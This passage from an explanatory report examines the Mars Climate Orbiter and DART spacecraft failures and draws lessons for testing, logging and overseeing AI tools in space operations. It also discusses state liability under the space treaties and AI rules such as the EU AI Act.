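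The navigators passed on their doubts by email instead of through the formal system for reporting anomalies, which would have kept the problem open until somebody resolved it. Some team members did not know what that system was for. The navigation staff were also working on three missions at once. In the board's second report, NASA blamed the project's leaders for not giving people the authority and responsibility to publicise problems they found.

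Meanwhile, the estimate of how close the orbiter would come to Mars kept falling:

| When | Lowest altitude at arrival |
|---|---|
| Target of the last planned correction, 15 September | 226 km |
| Estimates during the following week | 150 to 170 km |
| About an hour before arrival | As low as 110 km |
| Calculated after the loss, with the correct units | 57 km |

The estimate of 110 km may have looked safe because the team believed that the orbiter could survive at 80 km. That left a margin of 30 km, which was less than the 40 to 60 km by which the estimate had just fallen. The board criticised the team's statistical analysis of these errors as inadequate.

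An optional fifth correction could have raised the path. A request for it was discussed shortly before the arrival sequence began, but the team had not prepared or tested the manoeuvre and had no go/no-go criteria. The sequence already running on board left no time to send the commands and check the result. A change could also have delayed the orbiter's next task, relaying data for a lander due in December. The board found that neither the navigators nor the spacecraft team fully understood how critical the correction was, and that scientists with expert knowledge of Mars were not fully involved in the decision.

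The correction might have saved the orbiter even if nobody had found the mistake in the units. If the team had acted during the final week to raise the estimated altitude from 150–170 km back to 226 km, the true altitude would have risen by 56 to 76 km, from 57 km to roughly 113–133 km.

If the team had started a decision record when it first listed the correction as an option, it would have seen months earlier that the entries for criteria, tested commands and the person in charge were blank. Filling in the record during the last hour would have been too late. The uncertainty about who was responsible was a real problem, since the board kept having to ask "Who's in charge?"

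After the loss, the navigators consulted the spacecraft engineers on 27 September, and the error was found two days later. If they had talked in April, finding it might have taken longer, because nobody yet knew how serious the problem was.

### DART

DART was a NASA spacecraft that was supposed to approach an old communications satellite, MUBLCOM, without human help. In April 2005, it used too much fuel, hit the satellite and ended its planned 24-hour mission after about 11 hours. Operators had noticed navigation problems but could not intervene, because DART had no means of receiving commands.

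According to NASA's *Overview of the DART Mishap Investigation Results*, DART's software continually compared the spacecraft's estimated position with its sensor measurements. When the two differed too much, the software discarded the estimate and started again, using a GPS receiver's velocity measurement, which was wrong by about 0.6 metres per second. The new estimate then drifted until the software reset it again, about once every three minutes. DART repeatedly fired its thrusters to correct errors that were partly in the estimate rather than in its actual path.

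The investigation board used telemetry, hardware tests and simulations to trace these errors to choices that people had made before launch:

| What went wrong in flight | Earlier choice |
|---|---|
| The GPS velocity was wrong | The team never installed a fix for this known fault |
| The software relied on that velocity after a reset | A poorly documented change introduced this, and most of the team thought the value was unused |
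| The estimate could not recover | The team changed how much weight the software gave to measurements, and skipped proper testing to keep the launch date |
| DART never measured its distance with its close-range sensor | It had to pass through a sphere of 6.3 metres radius to start doing so, and missed by less than 2 metres |
| Collision avoidance failed | It used the same navigation data as the guidance system |

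The first problem had not appeared in simulations because the simulated receiver measured velocity perfectly. The last problem left DART without an independent check. At the moment of impact, DART was approaching MUBLCOM at 1.5 metres per second, while its navigation system calculated that it was 130 metres away and retreating.

The board also reran the calculations with the original weighting and found that the cycle of resets would have stopped. This is strong evidence that the late change mattered, and the board could obtain it only because the old setting and the preflight test data still existed. But the change was one of several causes. Scott Croomes, who chaired the board, told reporters that there was "not one single cause", according to *A Wealth of Errors Led to DART Spacecraft’s Failure, Chief Investigator Says*.

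Even after a thorough investigation, people can disagree about what lesson to draw. The board recommended stricter government control over the design of complex missions, but NASA headquarters thought the existing type of contract could work with better review and management. Outsiders cannot fully judge the dispute because NASA withheld the full report under export-control rules.

### What carries over to modern AI

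Neither spacecraft used a learned model, but their failures are relevant because an AI tool also depends on its inputs, settings and tests. A detector trained on data in pound-seconds would give misleading scores if someone switched the data to newton-seconds. Retraining a model or moving its alarm threshold can change its behaviour as much as DART's late change did, so either change needs to be recorded and tested. If a second AI model checks the first using the same faulty telemetry, both may be wrong.

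DART's analysts had considered what would happen if a navigation component failed completely, but not if it kept running and performed badly. A team testing an AI tool should therefore give it slightly wrong, late and incomplete data, as well as cut the data off.

DART's investigators could read the code and find the step that used the bad velocity. A neural network is harder to investigate this way because its behaviour is spread over many numerical weights. Investigators usually have to replay the case instead, changing one input at a time, which requires the exact model and data. If an outside company supplies the model, the contract should require the company to keep the old version available. Otherwise, a replay may be impossible after the next update.

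### Which state has to pay

A mishap board looks for causes that an organisation can control. If a spacecraft damages another country's property, the governments also have to settle who pays, and two treaties apply.

Article VI of the United Nations' *Treaty on Principles Governing the Activities of States* (1967), usually called the Outer Space Treaty, makes states responsible for their national activities in space, including those of private companies. The appropriate state must authorise a company's activities and supervise them continuously. Under Article VII, a state that launches an object, procures its launch, or provides the territory or facility for the launch is liable for damage the object causes to another state or its people. Several states can therefore be liable for damage caused by the same satellite.

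Article II of the United Nations' *Convention on International Liability for Damage Caused by Space Objects* (1972), or Liability Convention, makes launching states absolutely liable for damage on the ground or to aircraft in flight, so the victim does not have to prove fault. Damage to another state's spacecraft anywhere else falls under Article III, which makes the launching state liable only if it, or someone for whom it is responsible, was at fault.

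DART's collision would not have led to a claim under Article III, because both spacecraft were American. If MUBLCOM had belonged to another country, the untested change and the uncorrected GPS error would have been good evidence of fault. But that country would have had to obtain the evidence, and the Convention does not require an operator to keep a decision record or hand one over.

The law has rarely been tested. Pedrazzi (2008), in *Outer Space, Liability for Damage*, had found only one claim under the Convention, for a Soviet satellite that scattered radioactive debris over Canada in 1978. Canada asked for about 6 million Canadian dollars and accepted about half, and the Soviet Union never explicitly admitted liability. Because the debris fell on land, liability did not depend on fault. When two governments cannot agree on a claim, either can have a commission set up, but its decision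 is binding only if both have agreed to be bound by it.

*New Avenues of Space Sustainability* (2026) calls fault liability in orbit "nearly inoperative in practice". Without good tracking before a collision, a claimant cannot prove which object and operator were at fault, whether or not AI was used.

### "Fault" when an operator follows or ignores a warning

Neither treaty defines fault. Chatzipanagiotis (2020), in *Whose Fault Is It?*, argues that fault means failing to behave reasonably to prevent the damage. To decide what was reasonable, lawyers can consider technical standards, codes of conduct, normal industry practice and the duty in Article IX of the Outer Space Treaty to act with "due regard" to other states' interests. A claimant must also show that the fault caused the damage and that the damage was foreseeable.

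Suppose an AI tool warns of a failing thruster, the operator dismisses the warning, and the satellite drifts into another country's satellite. If only one in 1,441 of the tool's alerts was real, as in the worst case calculated earlier, many careful operators would have done the same, even though the dismissal looks negligent in hindsight. The decision would be much harder to defend if one alert in 15 was real and the operator had time to check the warning.

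An operator who follows a recommendation to move a spacecraft and causes a collision may have acted reasonably on the information displayed, while somebody else skipped a test or chose a bad threshold. If the launching state is responsible for both people, the claimant only needs to show that one of them was at fault, not which one. The claim is harder to make if the mistake was in software from a foreign supplier for which that state is not responsible.

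Lawyers disagree about how well the present rules can handle such cases:

- **The existing law still works, but fault is hard to prove.** Chatzipanagiotis thinks that AI does not change who is responsible, because people or organisations still own and operate the spacecraft. Fault could lie in the training data, the testing, the warnings about the tool's limits or a design that gives the operator too little time to react. Chatzipanagiotis favours non-binding international rules and safety standards, partly because states are so reluctant to negotiate new treaties.
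- **A machine's decision is not a person's fault.** Chatzipanagiotis also cites an opposing view, that a choice made by an intelligent spacecraft does not meet the wording of Article III. The state would still be responsible under Article VI of the Outer Space Treaty.
- **AI undermines the whole idea of fault.** The law firm Taylor Wessing warns of a "near-total erosion" of fault as a basis for liability in space, since it is a human concept and even a neural network's creators may be unable to explain its decisions.
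- **States should amend the Convention.** Li (2024), in *Autonomizing Outer Space*, proposes standards of care that depend on how much autonomy the software has, with stricter ones where people have little control. Once such standards exist, Li would also limit absolute liability for damage on the ground to AI that had not been properly certified.

The first view is the most convincing for an AI tool that advises an operator. A person makes the final decision, and other people choose the tool, test it and set its threshold. A court can assess those choices without understanding every calculation in the model, much as DART's board traced an autonomous collision to skipped tests. The case for new rules is stronger when software learns and acts by itself, because its developers may be unable to foresee a particular decision.

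Comparing the software with a human operator helps establish fault only in some cases. Chatzipanagiotis suggests, as a minimum, that there is fault if a reasonable person operating a conventional spacecraft would probably have avoided the damage. This could work for a slow approach like DART's. It would set too low a standard for tasks that software does better than people, and it makes no sense for tasks that no person could do.

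A serious drawback of Li's proposal to relax absolute liability is that people on the ground could have to bear the loss when a certified model makes an unexpected mistake. They should not have to, because they did not choose to take part in the mission and cannot inspect its software.

### Binding rules and guidance

The treaties bind states, which pass duties on to operators through licences and national laws. Other rules apply more directly to the people building or using AI tools, but many of the documents that deal specifically with AI in space are only guidance:

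| Document | Status | Relevance to an AI-assisted decision |
|---|---|---|
| NASA's mishap procedure, NPR 8621.1 | Binding within NASA | Requires staff to report and investigate mishaps, with or without AI |
| White House budget office memorandum M-25-21 (April 2025) | Binding on US federal agencies | Requires testing, monitoring and human oversight of "high-impact" AI |
| NASA's framework for the ethical use of AI (2021) | Guidance | Sets out principles such as accountability and transparency |
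| Machine-learning handbook from ECSS, the European space standards body (2024) | Guidance | Advises on developing and testing machine learning for space |
| United Nations space sustainability guidelines (2019) | Guidance | Could help to show what careful operation means |
| EU AI Act (2024) | Binding for the uses it covers | Requires logs and human oversight for high-risk systems |
| EU Space Act, as proposed in June 2025 | Not binding unless adopted | Would set common rules on safety, resilience and sustainability |

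The American memorandum defines high-impact AI partly by its effect on safety and on high-value government property, so it could cover a tool whose output largely determines the commands sent to an expensive spacecraft. It probably wouldn't cover a tool that only searches manuals.

A contract can make guidance binding. If ESA makes following a standard a condition of a contract, the supplier has to comply even though the law does not require it. After an accident, a claimant could also use guidance to show what a reasonable operator would have done.

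The EU AI Act applies to only part of space operations. It excludes systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, and systems developed solely for scientific research. Its list of high-risk uses does not mention spacecraft operations, so a tool that monitors a science satellite's battery would probably not count as high-risk. The list does include safety components of critical digital infrastructure, which might cover a tool that helps run a satellite communications network.

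Organisations that use high-risk systems must generally keep those systems' automatic logs for at least six months. Six months would be too short for many spacecraft faults. The loose temperature sensor on Sentinel-3A took 18 months to become obvious, so a team that deleted its logs after six months would have lost the earliest evidence. Records of important decisions should last at least as long as the mission, and longer if an investigation or claim is still open.

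The European Commission's draft EU Space Act would apply from 2030 to European operators and to foreign ones that provide space services in the EU. Its safety rules would include collision avoidance. Operators can use the draft for planning, but until the European Parliament and the member states adopt it, it creates no legal duty to keep a decision record or to have a person approve a manoeuvre.
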